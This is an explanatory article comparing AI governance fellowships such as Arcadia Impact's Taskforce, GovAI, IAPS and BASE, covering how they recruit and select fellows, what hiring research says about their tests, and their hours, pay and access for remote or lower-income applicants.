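# Fellowships in AI governance for reducing catastrophic risk: how they recruit, mentor and produce research

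## What governance fellowships are and why they exist

An AI governance fellowship is a programme, usually about three months long, in which people do supervised research or policy work on how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. Fellows range from recent graduates to people with established careers in law, engineering, public administration or security. Think tanks run several of these programmes, as do organisations that exist mainly to bring newcomers into the field. London-based Arcadia Impact, for example, runs the part-time AI Governance Taskforce, in which senior and mid-career professionals work remotely in small research teams for twelve weeks.

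AI governance means the laws, institutions, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of these things. In his lecture slides *Governing the AI Revolution*, Allan Dafoe defined the problem more ambitiously, as devising global norms, policies and institutions that best secure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. He added that someone can study a technology's dangers without thinking the technology is bad on balance or the dangers are probable, because it is enough that attention might reduce them.

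Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. The harm may be acute, arriving suddenly, or systemic, building up through many failures that feed one another. An acute example is an epidemic that a lone attacker starts with the help of an AI model. Luca Righetti, then at the think tank GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), estimated this risk in work that GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) summarises. Suppose AI helped science and engineering graduates plan an attack and increased the share who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The yearly chance of such an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, though these estimates are highly uncertain. A systemic example is "gradual disempowerment", roughly the worry that people lose income and bargaining power step by step as AI does more of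 the work. One group of mentors at MATS, a ten-week research fellowship centred on Berkeley, works on this problem.

The Taskforce covers both kinds. The call for its Autumn 2026 cohort, reposted in *Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce 2026* (Ogar, 2026), excludes general AI risk, corporate AI compliance and AI ethics.

The topics fellows study can be quite mundane. In 2025, one Taskforce team studied internal audit at companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. An internal auditor works inside a company but checks the managers' account of its risks. According to Ulster University, whose Centre for Legal Technology joined the project, this gives directors a more accurate picture of how large the risks are and how well the company manages them. Anyone working on this has to ask whom the auditor reports to, which records and systems the auditor may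 inspect, and whether an auditor without machine-learning training could tell a sound safety test from a poor one. Most of these questions are about law or accounting. In the Summer 2026 cohort, other teams had briefs on testing AI agents in military command and control, and on whether a weak international treaty on AI would be better than none.

### Courses, internships, jobs and field-building

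A fellow should finish with a piece of work as well as the knowledge a taught course provides. BlueDot Impact, for example, runs introductory courses on AI technology and governance for people considering a career in the field. GovAI's Policy Program falls between a course and a fellowship, but is closer to a course. It consists of twelve weeks of part-time guided self-study, workshops and seminars, with some practice on policy questions.

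Fellowships are harder to distinguish from internships. An intern is typically early in their career and does the work the host needs. In GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, fellows choose their own topic, spending two weeks exploring policy issues before settling on a proposal with a supervisor's input. But in IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, most fellows join their supervisor's existing work and only a limited number pursue their own proposal, so the programme could fairly be described as an internship with better mentoring.

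Unlike a fellowship, a job has no set end date and serves the employer's needs first. IAPS describes its fellowship as a talent development programme, and much of its purpose is to help fellows into their next post. GovAI also offers one-year visiting positions for Research Scholars, which are closer to employment, and some scholars stay on as staff.

People in AI governance call such efforts field-building, which means increasing the number, skill and connections of people working on a problem rather than working on the problem itself. Arcadia Impact is mostly a field-building organisation. Its July 2025 job advertisement, *Research Team Leads (x4)*, lists reading groups, research sprints and networking events among the organisation's activities. A research fellowship is unusual because it does both. Fellows train by producing research that somebody might use.

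### The reasoning behind the programmes

The argument for fellowships starts with the claim that the institutions that matter, above all government bodies, are usually short of expertise and staff. Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, makes this point in its 2025 report. He adds that officials often lack basic information about what current AI systems can do and do not see the full range of their policy options. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* gives the same reason for training people.

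This argument is plausible, but Garfinkel doesn't quantify the shortage, and GovAI itself offers one of the remedies. The argument also assumes that a lack of trained people holds the institutions back. A ministry might have no AI specialists because its salaries are too low or its minister doesn't care about the subject, in which case training more fellows would change little. The field also lacks people outside research. GovAI reports growing demand for operations and communications staff, programme managers and people who deal with policymakers, and it planned a trial "Applied Track" in summer 2026 for fellows with such experience.

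The next step is that capable people exist, but work elsewhere. The Taskforce's call names law, economics, political science, several branches of engineering and philosophy among the backgrounds it wants. People do seem willing to move. GovAI reported that applications to its main fellowship had grown more than a hundredfold in three years, and GovAI's figures for 2025 show them nearly doubling again, from 9,700 to 18,000, for 81 places. That is over 220 applications per place. (These are applications, not people, and they show nothing about how many applicants were suitable.)

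If 18,000 applications arrive in a year, the field must lack something narrower than interest: experience, judgement, supervisors' time, or posts to move into. The Taskforce thinks it lacks experience, so it looks for people who already have a profession. This assumes that professional knowledge transfers. An auditor's understanding of boards may carry over well to an AI company, but her sense of what a test result proves may not.

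Another way to avoid the transfer problem is to teach people who already hold the posts, as Imperial College London does. According to *Imperial launches new cohort of AI Policy Fellows* (Ford, 2024), 19 fellows, including officials from the UK's health and transport departments, were to work with the university's academics on AI policy for six months. Nobody has to change career, but such a scheme can only reach people whom government has already hired, so it doesn't help a think tank or standards body that needs someone new.

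GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* lists what a three-month fellowship should provide: a research project, deeper knowledge of the field, and connections with researchers and practitioners. The Taskforce's organisers speak of "credentials and connections". Newcomers learn what they don't know by writing a paper, and a supervisor catches the errors that outsiders make. The paper also gives employers something to judge when the rest of a fellow's CV is in another field, such as engineering or tax law, and the supervisor can vouch for the fellow.

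It is unclear whether these fellowships give fellows enough time. A Taskforce associate who works eight hours a week for twelve weeks puts in 96 hours, or about two and a half weeks of full-time work. Even full-time fellows seem to find three months short. IAPS reports that more than half of its last cohort extended their fellowships by four to twelve weeks, though some of them may have done so because they had no job to go to yet.

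One version of the argument is that some fellows change career. Tereza, a 2024 IAPS fellow, is an example of the intended outcome. She led a consultation of civil society groups before the Paris AI Action Summit, under a supervisor at the non-profit The Future Society, and then joined The Future Society to continue related work. It is difficult to know what would have happened without the programme, because people who apply for a fellowship in AI governance are often already on their way into the field. A count of alumni in relevant jobs therefore includes some who would have got there anyway, perhaps a few months later. The argument also assumes that former fellows improve decisions once they are in these jobs. Fellows go to AI companies as well as to governments, and a further argument is needed to show that one more informed employee makes a company's models safer.

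The other route is for the research itself to inform a decision. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* gives examples of research reaching policymakers. One report on open-sourcing AI models became the basis for a forthcoming OECD report, and witnesses cited a paper on frontier AI regulation in testimony to both houses of the US Congress. But GovAI presents these as the work of its researchers, so they don't show that a newcomer's twelve-week project can do the same. Nor does a citation show that a decision changed. The Taskforce tries to bring research closer to decisions by assigning each project a possible reader from the start. Elizabeth Dearden-Williams of the UK's AI Security Institute was the expert for a Summer 2026 project on risk scenarios for government, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) acknowledges her guidance and feedback. She has therefore probably read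 the work, but this doesn't establish that her institute has acted on it.

The relative importance of research and career changes depends on how soon the major decisions about AI will be made. MATS tells applicants to its policy track that decisions made in the next 6 to 12 months will shape oversight of AI for years. If that is right, most fellows who change careers will gain influence too late to affect those decisions, and the case for the programmes rests largely on their research. If important decisions keep coming for a decade, a mediocre first paper hardly matters so long as its author stays in the field and improves.

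### From one research group to a run of cohorts

GovAI began at Yale University in 2016 with Dafoe as its founding director. It became a centre at the University of Oxford in 2018 and published its first research agenda that year. GovAI's *Annual Report 2020* mentions a Governance of AI Fellowship, with applications due to open in spring 2021. According to GovAI, it left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, and Garfinkel took over as director.

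Universities also started fellowships. The Berkeley AI Policy Hub opened in 2022 for graduate students from the university's own departments, and had 18 fellows over three cohorts, according to CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*. GovAI piloted its remote Policy Program, which people could combine with a job or a degree, in 2023 and ran an improved version in 2025. Sixteen people completed that version, and 90% of those who answered GovAI's survey would strongly recommend it, though this measures satisfaction among a very small group.

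The Taskforce's start is harder to date because Arcadia Impact's calls for applicants give no founding year, but two documents narrow it down. Good Ancestors' *AI Governance Summer Fellowship* describes a 2024-25 programme that Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, ran with the Taskforce. Seven fellows and one research manager produced two papers. One argued that Pacific Island nations could use their combined influence at the United Nations to shape global rules on AI safety, and the other proposed an Australian AI safety and security institute that could later serve the region. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a February 2025 paper on how sure one can be of a structured argument that an AI system is safe, thanks Justin Olive and Ben R Smith of Arcadia Impact for "initiating and project managing" the Taskforce. It also mentions a phase of advice before the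 project started, so the Taskforce was probably at work by the second half of 2024.

It has grown since. In July 2025 Arcadia Impact advertised for up to four team leaders, each to run one or two teams. In 2026 it recruited for three cohorts. Applications for the winter cohort closed on 12 January (Arcadia Impact, *Final weekend*, 2026), the summer cohort ran from 1 June to 21 August, and applications for the autumn cohort closed on 31 August. The summer teams' papers include *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Machado and colleagues, 2026), a survey that grew out of a brief on how such countries might legislate "red lines", limits that AI developers and users must not cross.

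The full-time programmes expanded over the same period. GovAI went from two cohorts a year to three in 2025, with its first American edition in Washington, and counts 81 fellows for the year, a rise of 125%. (Garfinkel's foreword to the same report gives 74 for the full-time programme, so part-time fellows may account for the gap, but GovAI doesn't explain it.) GovAI planned for around 100 fellows in 2026, and its website now gives a yearly figure above that. IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows in spring 2027.

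### The main programmes compared

Research associates at the Future Impact Group (FIG) work 5 to 10 hours a week for twelve weeks on projects led by experienced researchers. The projects in FIG's *Our Fellowship*, from the spring 2025 round, cover governance, technical AI safety and moral philosophy, including the question of whether AI systems could be sentient.

| Programme | Part-time or full-time | Individual or team | Main product |
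|---|---|---|---|
| Arcadia Impact's Taskforce | Part-time | Team of four plus a leader | Research paper or policy brief |
| FIG fellowship | Part-time | Associates on a lead's project | Research for that project |
| GovAI Seasonal Fellowships | Full-time, with rare exceptions | Individual | Report, article, op-ed or blog post |
| GovAI Policy Program | Part-time | Cohort studying together | Training, with no set research output |
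| IAPS AI Policy Fellowship | Full-time by default | Individual, with a mentor | Publishable report, or hands-on policy work |
| MATS policy track | Ten weeks, weekly hours unstated | Mostly individual, some teams | Memo, regulatory comment, specification or paper |

Full-time fellows generally each get their own project, while the Taskforce divides one among several people. The difference in working hours probably explains much of this. Four associates working eight hours a week for twelve weeks supply 384 hours in total, about what one full-time fellow works in ten weeks, and they spend some of those hours coordinating with one another.

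## How experienced professionals are recruited and selected

Arcadia Impact fills the Taskforce through open calls. Its summer 2026 call was aimed at senior or mid-career professionals moving into AI governance. The autumn call, as reposted by Ogar, sets no minimum years of experience and requires no degree, so assessors decide who counts as experienced. Besides lawyers, economists and engineers, the organisers will consider managers, specialists in international relations and people from the humanities.

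Applicants must want to leave an established career for work on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. They must also be able to keep up the eight hours a week for the whole cohort. (Arcadia Impact doesn't pay associates, which excludes some people before anyone reads their applications.)

The call excludes general AI risk, corporate AI compliance and AI ethics, but doesn't define them. Presumably it rules out projects such as helping a bank meet its duties under the EU's AI Act or studying bias in recruitment software. The exclusion applies to what people want to work on, whatever their previous jobs. A bank's compliance officer might have been an excellent choice for the 2025 project on internal audit at frontier AI companies. That project is itself close to corporate compliance, and probably qualified because of the scale of harm the auditors would be looking for.

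The calls appear on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, where many users already consider advanced AI a major danger. Ogar's repost reached a wider audience, since his site lists scholarships and jobs of all kinds. GovAI also uses personal recommendations. Its job advertisement *Talent Program Manager* mentions expanding a "referral pipeline" and possibly piloting a programme for senior visitors. Referrals can reach senior people who would never fill in an application form, but they favour people whom someone in the field already knows.

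### The stages of an application

Applicants for the autumn 2026 cohort send a CV and short written answers. Shortlisted applicants do a written task for a project they choose, then have an interview.

Assessors use the CV and a few paragraphs of written answers to judge motivation and readiness to move, awareness of frontier AI risk, judgement about priorities, the transfer of existing expertise, self-direction and clarity of reasoning. A CV shows what someone has done, but it is poor evidence that they can research an unfamiliar subject. The answers help fill this gap. An air-accident investigator, for example, can explain how she would study AI incidents, and the assessor can see whether she recognises the limits of the comparison with aircraft. Awareness of frontier AI risk is harder for outsiders to show. A few weeks' reading can supply much of it, so a low score may only mean that the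 applicant came across the field recently.

Shortlisted candidates see the project briefs before they do the written task. Arcadia Impact (2026) advertised five projects in its winter call. One was to stress-test a safety case for loss of control, the danger that an AI system escapes its operators' control. Another was to study the same danger using open-source intelligence, which is information anyone can lawfully obtain. To take an invented example, a task for the safety-case project might ask candidates to find the weakest step in a one-page argument. This would test something close to the actual work and show whether they had read the brief carefully. Applying by project also helps with team composition. The four best applicants might all be lawyers, who would make a poor team if half the project's questions were about engineering.

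Arcadia Impact never asks associates for a writing sample. This is sensible for mid-career applicants, because civil servants and auditors often can't share their best work, and a published article may owe a lot to its editor. The task also gives everyone applying to a project the same subject, but it is too short to show whether someone can sustain an argument through a full paper. When Arcadia Impact recruited team leaders in 2025, it did ask for writing samples, presumably because leaders edit everyone else's drafts. It was willing to take leaders with no speciality within AI governance if they had a strong skill from another field.

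The organisers describe the interview as a chance to get to know candidates and discuss their applications in more detail. An interviewer can ask a candidate to defend a claim from the written task, which is useful because a language model can now draft a respectable answer. The interviewer can also ask how the candidate will find the eight hours a week, since a team loses a quarter of its associates' time if one drops out.

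GovAI's process is similar but slower. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, which covers projects outside traditional research, applicants first submit a written application. Those selected take an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes, followed by a paid work test, an interview and reference checks. References are useful because a former manager knows whether the applicant meets deadlines. GovAI closed applications on 12 July 2026 for a fellowship starting on 18 January, whereas the Taskforce's summer cohort started about three weeks after its deadline. Few people could arrange three months away from a senior job in three weeks, though many could find eight hours a week. GovAI says it can sometimes adjust the terms for exceptional senior candidates.

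### How many people apply

Arcadia Impact calls the Taskforce selective but does not appear to publish the number of applicants, so outsiders cannot calculate its acceptance rate. The five winter projects had 20 places in total if each had a team of four associates. The ERA fellowship, which covers technical AI safety as well as governance, plans to take 30 to 35 fellows for winter 2027, according to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

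GovAI reports 18,000 applications and 81 Seasonal Fellows in 2025, or roughly one fellow for every 220 applications. If the report's other count of 74 fellows is right, the ratio is one for every 243. Neither ratio is an exact acceptance rate, because fellows who started in January 2025 must have applied before that year began, and some of the applications GovAI received in 2025 were probably for 2026.

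The competition may even have eased slightly. The 125% growth in fellows implies that there were 36 in 2024, when GovAI received 9,700 applications, or one fellow for every 269 applications.

The volume of applications limits how carefully reviewers can read each one. At five minutes each, 18,000 applications would take one person 1,500 hours, or almost nine months of full-time work. GovAI's job advertisement *Research Management Associate/Research Manager (Fellowship)* shows that fellowship staff do some of this grading, but the workload makes an automated test attractive.

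### Why programmes stack their tests

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 of them would do well. Assessors read the written applications and shortlist 80% of the suitable people and 10% of the others. The shortlist then has 40 suitable people and 95 of the 950 unsuitable ones, so only about 30% of the people on it are suitable.

If the shortlisted candidates then take a written task that works as well as the application and is independent of it, 32 of the 40 suitable candidates and between nine and ten of the 95 others will remain, so about 77% of those left will be suitable. Independent here means that, among suitable people, passing the application makes someone no more likely to pass the task, and the same holds among unsuitable people. The two stages together will have rejected 18 of the original 50 suitable candidates. If the programme has 20 places, this hardly matters to it because enough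 good candidates remain, but it matters to the 18 and perhaps to the field.

The tests are unlikely to be independent. An unsuitable candidate who writes fluently, for example, could pass both the application and the task. Suppose half of the 95 unsuitable candidates pass the task instead of a tenth, and 36 of the 40 suitable candidates pass. Then 36 of the roughly 84 people on the final list, or 43%, are suitable. If both tests measured exactly the same thing, everyone who passed one would pass the other and the share would stay at 30%. A programme therefore gains more by adding a different kind of test than by repeating one.

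The proportion of applicants who are suitable matters just as much. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants were suitable, the written application alone would produce a shortlist in which two-thirds of the candidates were suitable. A call for applications that states its exclusions frankly can raise the proportion, because some unsuitable people will decide not to apply.

### What research on hiring suggests

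Real tests predict job performance much less well than the invented ones. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of pooled studies on how well hiring methods predict job performance, measured as a correlation from 0 (no prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction). Structured interviews, in which all candidates get the same questions and are scored in the same way, ranked highest. The estimates fell by 0.10 to 0.20 for most methods that had previously ranked high.

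The fall is due to a statistical adjustment called the correction for range restriction. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores will be close together, and the test will seem to predict less well among them than among all applicants. Researchers used to adjust the correlations upwards to account for this. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested existing employees hired by other means, so the employees' scores were not very restricted and the adjustment was too large.

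*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains what this means for employers. The table lists some of its figures alongside the closest equivalents in a fellowship application. The third column gives the value that a method should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

| Method | Average correlation with job performance | Exceeded in about 9 settings in 10 | Closest equivalent in a fellowship application |
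|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | Interview with set questions and scoring |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 | Answers about frontier AI risk |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | The Taskforce's written task, GovAI's work test |
| General mental ability test | 0.31, later revised to 0.23 | 0.13 (before the revision) | GovAI's abstract reasoning test |
| Interests | 0.24 | −0.08 | Answers about motivation |
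| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | Open conversation |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | Length of career on the CV |

A correlation of 0.42 is less impressive than it may look. If interview scores and performance both follow bell curves, an employer who picks the higher scorer of two random applicants will get the better performer about 64% of the time. Picking the one with more years of experience works 52% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. In the invented example of 1,000 applicants, if the 50 suitable ones are those who would perform best, a shortlist of 135 based on a test that correlates 0.42 with performance would include about 20 of them instead of 40.

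The low figure for years of experience is awkward for the Taskforce because it gives assessors little reason to prefer someone with 25 years in a profession to someone with ten. Expertise may still be useful, since job knowledge tests measure it and predict performance well.

An interview to "get to know" a candidate sounds like an open conversation, which predicts less than half as well as a structured interview. However, Arcadia Impact's interviewers may well use set questions and a scoring sheet, in which case this criticism would not apply.

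The written task has decent support, but Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and job knowledge tests are generally unsuitable where people learn the necessary skills after they are hired. This partly applies to a fellowship for career changers. A tax lawyer who has never read a safety case might do badly on a task about one in September but be good at it by November.

Selection methods also differ in whom they exclude. The average score gap between Black and White candidates is 0.79 standard deviations on general mental ability tests, 0.67 on work samples and 0.23 in structured interviews. A short reasoning test is an easy way to screen 18,000 applications, but it predicts performance only modestly and has the widest gap of the three. The Taskforce doesn't list such a test among its stages, though its written task may have some of the same effect.

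Combining selection methods helps. Sackett and colleagues examined every combination of five common methods, including each method alone, and found an average correlation of 0.47.

All this evidence concerns ordinary jobs and may not apply to a twelve-week volunteer project. GovAI plans to use a new database of its alumni's careers to improve its selection. That should help, but the database covers only people GovAI accepted, so it can't show which rejected applicants would have done well. The narrow range of scores among accepted applicants will also make any good test look less predictive than it is.

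### Who gets in

IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 fellows and identifies ten as senior, which gives some idea of the experience that programmes value. Among the senior fellows, Yvette Bourcicot led teams that developed personnel policy for 1.4 million US Army soldiers and civilians. Robert Greer studies public finance at a school of government, and Fabio Garcia is a Marine Corps pilot. Michelle Parker, a former American diplomat, directs AI strategy for a network of more than 60 humanitarian organisations. The other 18 include undergraduates, doctoral students, engineers and civil servants.

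A biography can show that someone has expertise, but it seldom shows that the expertise carried over to AI governance work. Calvin Duff's biography comes closest to showing this. He spent a decade in the British Foreign Office and trained for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese. As a GovAI fellow, he then studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, and his language training must have helped him greatly with the sources.

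The biographies of all ten senior fellows mention work on AI, sometimes going back years. Duff had already been a fellow at GovAI, and Kristina Kempkey had done research at MATS and FIG. IAPS seems to have mostly chosen senior people who were already moving into AI governance, although a few biographies may describe work that the fellowship prompted.

Adam Buick, an associate on the Taskforce's internal audit project, was also already familiar with the subject. According to Ulster University, he contributed expertise in AI regulation to a team that asked which risks internal audit should cover, who should carry it out, how often, and what information the auditors should be able to see. A lawyer is especially useful on the last question, because access to information can depend on confidentiality duties and contracts.

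Less is known about most other associates. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) lists outside affiliations for all four of its associates: the University of Oxford, King's College London, the Future Ethics Lab and the Atlantic Council, an American foreign-policy think tank. Sebastian Kwon of the Atlantic Council helped write the section on what testers can establish when several AI agents work together, and Di Cooke of King's College London worked on how to specify a system's behaviour and check that it stays stable. These affiliations suggest relevant knowledge but don't show how senior anyone is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* and the survey by Schwab and colleagues give the Taskforce as their associates' only affiliation. The papers therefore don't show what share of associates are the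 mid-career professionals whom the calls address.

### Should programmes select for commitment?

The Taskforce's autumn call requires commitment to "a career reducing catastrophic and systemic risks from frontier AI". The winter call was aimed more broadly at professionals "considering a transition". The wording may have changed only because one text is a short advertisement and the other a list of requirements, but the change raises the question of whether commitment is a good selection criterion.

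The reasons to select for commitment to reducing catastrophic risk are mostly practical. Supervisors' time is scarce, and admitting someone who is merely curious takes a place from someone who would have stayed in the field. Commitment may also keep unpaid associates working when their main jobs get busy and teammates are waiting for a draft. Applicants who want to work on AI ethics would probably be happier in a different programme.

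There is not much evidence that it works. The nearest figure in the hiring research is the correlation of 0.24 for interests, and it varies so widely between settings that in some it is below zero. It also measures something else, since liking a kind of work is different from being committed to a cause, and performing well is different from staying. Applicants can easily learn what to write about their motivation, too. Regular readers of the Effective Altruism Forum will know the expected vocabulary, while an equally determined safety inspector from the chemical industry may not. (Selecting people who already intend to change career also flatters a programme's job statistics, whatever it teaches them.)

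The more serious objection is that a test of applicants' commitment can end up testing whether they hold the right beliefs. A nuclear safety engineer might think that loss of control over AI is very unlikely but hate bad safety arguments. She would be excellent at stress-testing a safety case, but she might score badly on "judgement about priorities" because the assessor could mistake her disagreement for poor judgement. Dafoe's point that one can study a technology's dangers without thinking them probable is a good reason to admit her.

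Shared assumptions can also affect the research. In the crisis preparedness paper, the team itself rated how effective and necessary government powers would be in scenarios such as an AI system escaping control. It rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. If everyone on a team finds the scenarios plausible for the same reasons, agreement between two raters is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper presents its results as provisional and recommends using a larger and more diverse group of experts.

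People who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. Schwab and colleagues take seriously Anton Leicht's argument that regulation by middle powers can do little to constrain frontier AI developers and may now be counterproductive. They conclude that the published record is not yet enough to settle the matter. Selecting for commitment evidently didn't stop the team from questioning whether such regulation is worthwhile, though this is milder dissent than doubting the risk itself.

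ERA looks for people committed to its mission but says it wants to see how they think through problems, "not just your conclusions". GovAI's applied track asks for serious interest in an AI governance career, openness to feedback and comfort in expressing uncertainty. For its Washington fellowship, GovAI promises intellectual diversity and bipartisanship. The applied track's wording seems the most defensible, because it requires commitment to the work without requiring a view on how large the risk is.

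Arcadia Impact could keep its requirement and reduce the danger by having someone mark the written task without seeing the answers about motivation. It could also check whether those answers predict who stays in the field. It would have to admit some people with mediocre motivation scores to do this, because it would learn very little from a cohort in which everyone scored highly.

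## Working hours, pay and remote participation

A Taskforce team of four associates who each work the minimum of eight hours a week has 384 hours over 12 weeks, compared with 480 for a full-time fellow who works 40 hours a week. The team would match the fellow if each associate worked ten hours a week. But a team spends more of its time on things other than research, so these totals overstate its research time relative to the fellow's.

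### Where the hours go

Two hours of meetings a week for each associate seems reasonable for a small team. At Oxford GAP, an earlier policy research group connected with FIG, people working five to ten hours a week met weekly in teams of two to five to work together and compare progress. Over twelve weeks, four associates meeting for two hours a week would spend 96 of their combined 384 hours in meetings. They must also read up on the subject, which would take another 80 hours at 20 hours each. That would leave 208 hours for gathering evidence, arguing about it and writing.

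A full-time fellow probably spends more time in meetings. IAPS fellows meet their mentor and a fellowship coordinator every week, and can discuss drafts in weekly work-in-progress sessions. But even with six hours of meetings a week and the same 20 hours of reading, a full-time fellow has 388 hours left, almost twice as many as the whole team has.

Meetings and reading take roughly the same time however many hours someone works, so a small difference in weekly hours makes a large difference to the time left for research. On the same assumptions, an associate has 52 hours for research over the whole programme if she works eight hours a week, 76 if she works ten, and only 16 if she works five. FIG accepts anything between five and ten, so associates at the bottom of the range can do little more than one well-defined task unless they skip most meetings or already know the subject. Prior knowledge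 also saves time in the Taskforce, where an auditor on a project about auditing can start writing in the second week.

The team leader's hours are additional to the associates'. In 2025 Arcadia Impact offered leaders £30 to £40 an hour for part-time or full-time work, but didn't state weekly hours in its advertisement. If a leader spent ten hours a week on one team, that would add 120 hours, nearly a third of what the associates supply. Some of that time would go to research, since leaders help with the substance as well as managing and editing.

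Working remotely saves travelling time but makes meetings harder to arrange. If a team has members in San Francisco, London, Nairobi and Singapore, a meeting at 8 a.m. in San Francisco in June starts at 4 p.m. in London, 6 p.m. in Nairobi and 11 p.m. in Singapore. The member in London is still at work, and moving the meeting to her evening would put it in the middle of the night in Singapore. A team like this has to do much of its work through shared documents and comments, or choose members whose evenings overlap.

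### What the programmes pay

Arcadia Impact pays its team leaders but not its associates. At the leaders' rates, the 384 hours that four associates supply would cost between £11,520 and £15,360. GovAI pays a single fellow about as much. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lists a salary of £12,000 for twelve weeks in London, plus help with travel and lunch on weekdays. *Summer Fellowship 2025* listed £11,000.

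IAPS pays fellows $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000, with an extra $3,000 for those based in Washington or London. Fellows also get access to healthcare benefits and $500 for professional development.

Part-time fellowships can also pay. In the first half of 2025, the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* offered $5,000 for an average of five hours a week and helped fellows promote their own policy proposals. The Center for Humane Technology's *Emerging Voices in AI and Society Fellowship* pays a higher rate, though it focuses on AI and society instead of catastrophic risk. Its three fellows get $30,000 each for 15 hours a week over six months.

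The table shows these sums as hourly rates, assuming full-time fellows work 40 hours a week for twelve weeks. It leaves out travel, meals and the IAPS supplements.

| Programme | Working time | Pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce | 8 hours a week, 12 weeks | None | None |
| GovAI, London | Full-time, 12 weeks | £12,000 | £25 |
| GovAI, Washington | Full-time, 12 weeks | $21,000 | About $44 |
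| IAPS | Full-time, 12 weeks | $18,000 or $24,000 | $37.50 or $50 |
| FAS, 2025 | 5 hours a week, 24 weeks | $5,000 | About $42 |
| Center for Humane Technology | 15 hours a week, 6 months | $30,000 | About $76 |

FAS paid about as much per hour as the full-time programmes, so short hours alone don't explain why the Taskforce doesn't pay its associates. But a $5,000 stipend for each associate would be expensive because Arcadia Impact runs several teams in each cohort, and Arcadia might have to admit fewer people.

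### Who can afford to take part

Full-time pay suits people early in their careers much better than senior professionals. A lawyer on £90,000 a year earns about £20,800 in twelve weeks. If she gave that up for GovAI's £12,000, she would be nearly £9,000 worse off before tax, and she might have no job to return to. A graduate on £26,000 would double his income for the same period. The higher IAPS rate for senior fellows narrows this gap but can't remove the risk that comes with resigning.

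The lawyer could join the Taskforce without losing any salary. She would need to find the equivalent of a sixth working day each week, which is much easier with predictable hours and no young children. Someone on a low wage who relies on extra shifts would lose about £1,250 by giving up 96 hours of work at £13 an hour. The Taskforce's format therefore makes it easier for people with good jobs to take part, but harder for people who are short of money or time, including carers and many freelancers.

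Paid part-time places would help both groups, but the full-time programmes offer few. IAPS reserves them for exceptional candidates with jobs or other commitments and reduces the stipend in proportion. In Washington, GovAI may arrange a part-time fellowship for researchers at local think tanks, government staff and local professionals whose work is relevant to AI governance. Many of these people are already close to the field, and someone further from it, such as an insurance underwriter in Chicago, would have to find another way in.

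Immigration rules exclude some applicants. GovAI can sponsor three-month work visas for London, but in Washington it takes only people who already have the right to work in the United States. IAPS has the same rule for Washington and doesn't sponsor work visas for London. Its remote option is open to more people, although IAPS can't hire in every country and remote fellows must spend the first two weeks in Washington. IAPS pays for their travel and accommodation and writes an invitation letter, but they have to obtain the visa themselves. The Taskforce is entirely remote, so nobody needs a visa to attend.

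FIG says it works remotely and part-time to find researchers whom other programmes miss because of where they live or how much time they have. Its fellows probably form weaker personal connections as a result, and such connections are a large part of what a fellowship is meant to provide. IAPS reports that fellows who choose Washington count building relationships in the office among the most valuable parts of the programme. Having chosen to be there, they may value office life more than most, but a weekly video call very likely gives people fewer chances to meet a future employer than an office does.

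### The BASE Fellowship

Remote work can also help a programme reach a group scattered across several continents. Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) runs a part-time remote fellowship for Black researchers, students and professionals in AI safety, governance and security. Before the first cohort, BASE held its reading group twice a week, once at a convenient time for North America and once at a convenient time for West and East Africa. More than 400 people had filled in the fellowship's interest form.

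BASE argues that many of the researchers it has found are outside the networks from which AI safety organisations usually recruit, and that funders are unlikely to notice them soon. It also argues that members of existing safety teams have similar backgrounds and may therefore make the same mistakes when they imagine how AI could cause harm. The second argument is plausible and doesn't depend on how many fellows eventually get jobs, but BASE gives no example of a risk that its researchers caught and the usual teams missed.

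BASE originally planned four weeks of training and eight weeks of mentored research at 20 hours a week. The total of 240 hours is two and a half times what a Taskforce associate contributes. BASE budgeted $144,000 to pay 30 fellows, which is $4,800 each, or $20 an hour.

BASE did not raise money on that scale. *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, its later funding appeal for a technical training course, reports about $15,000 raised over twelve months, enough to pay three fellows at the planned rate. Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026) lists mentoring, research experience and training as benefits for the second cohort, but no stipend. BASE names financial difficulties among the obstacles that keep capable people out of technical AI safety, and remote participation removes the cost of moving but doesn't replace lost earnings. The appeal includes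 $8,800 in stipends for the training course, which would give each participant $220 if all 40 shared it equally.

The second cohort runs for 13 weeks from September to December 2026. Applicants say how many hours they have each week and how they will fit the fellowship around their other commitments. This is more flexible than a fixed minimum and lets mentors choose projects that fit the hours available. Such flexibility would be awkward in a Taskforce team, where one person's slow week can delay three others.

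### A taught alternative

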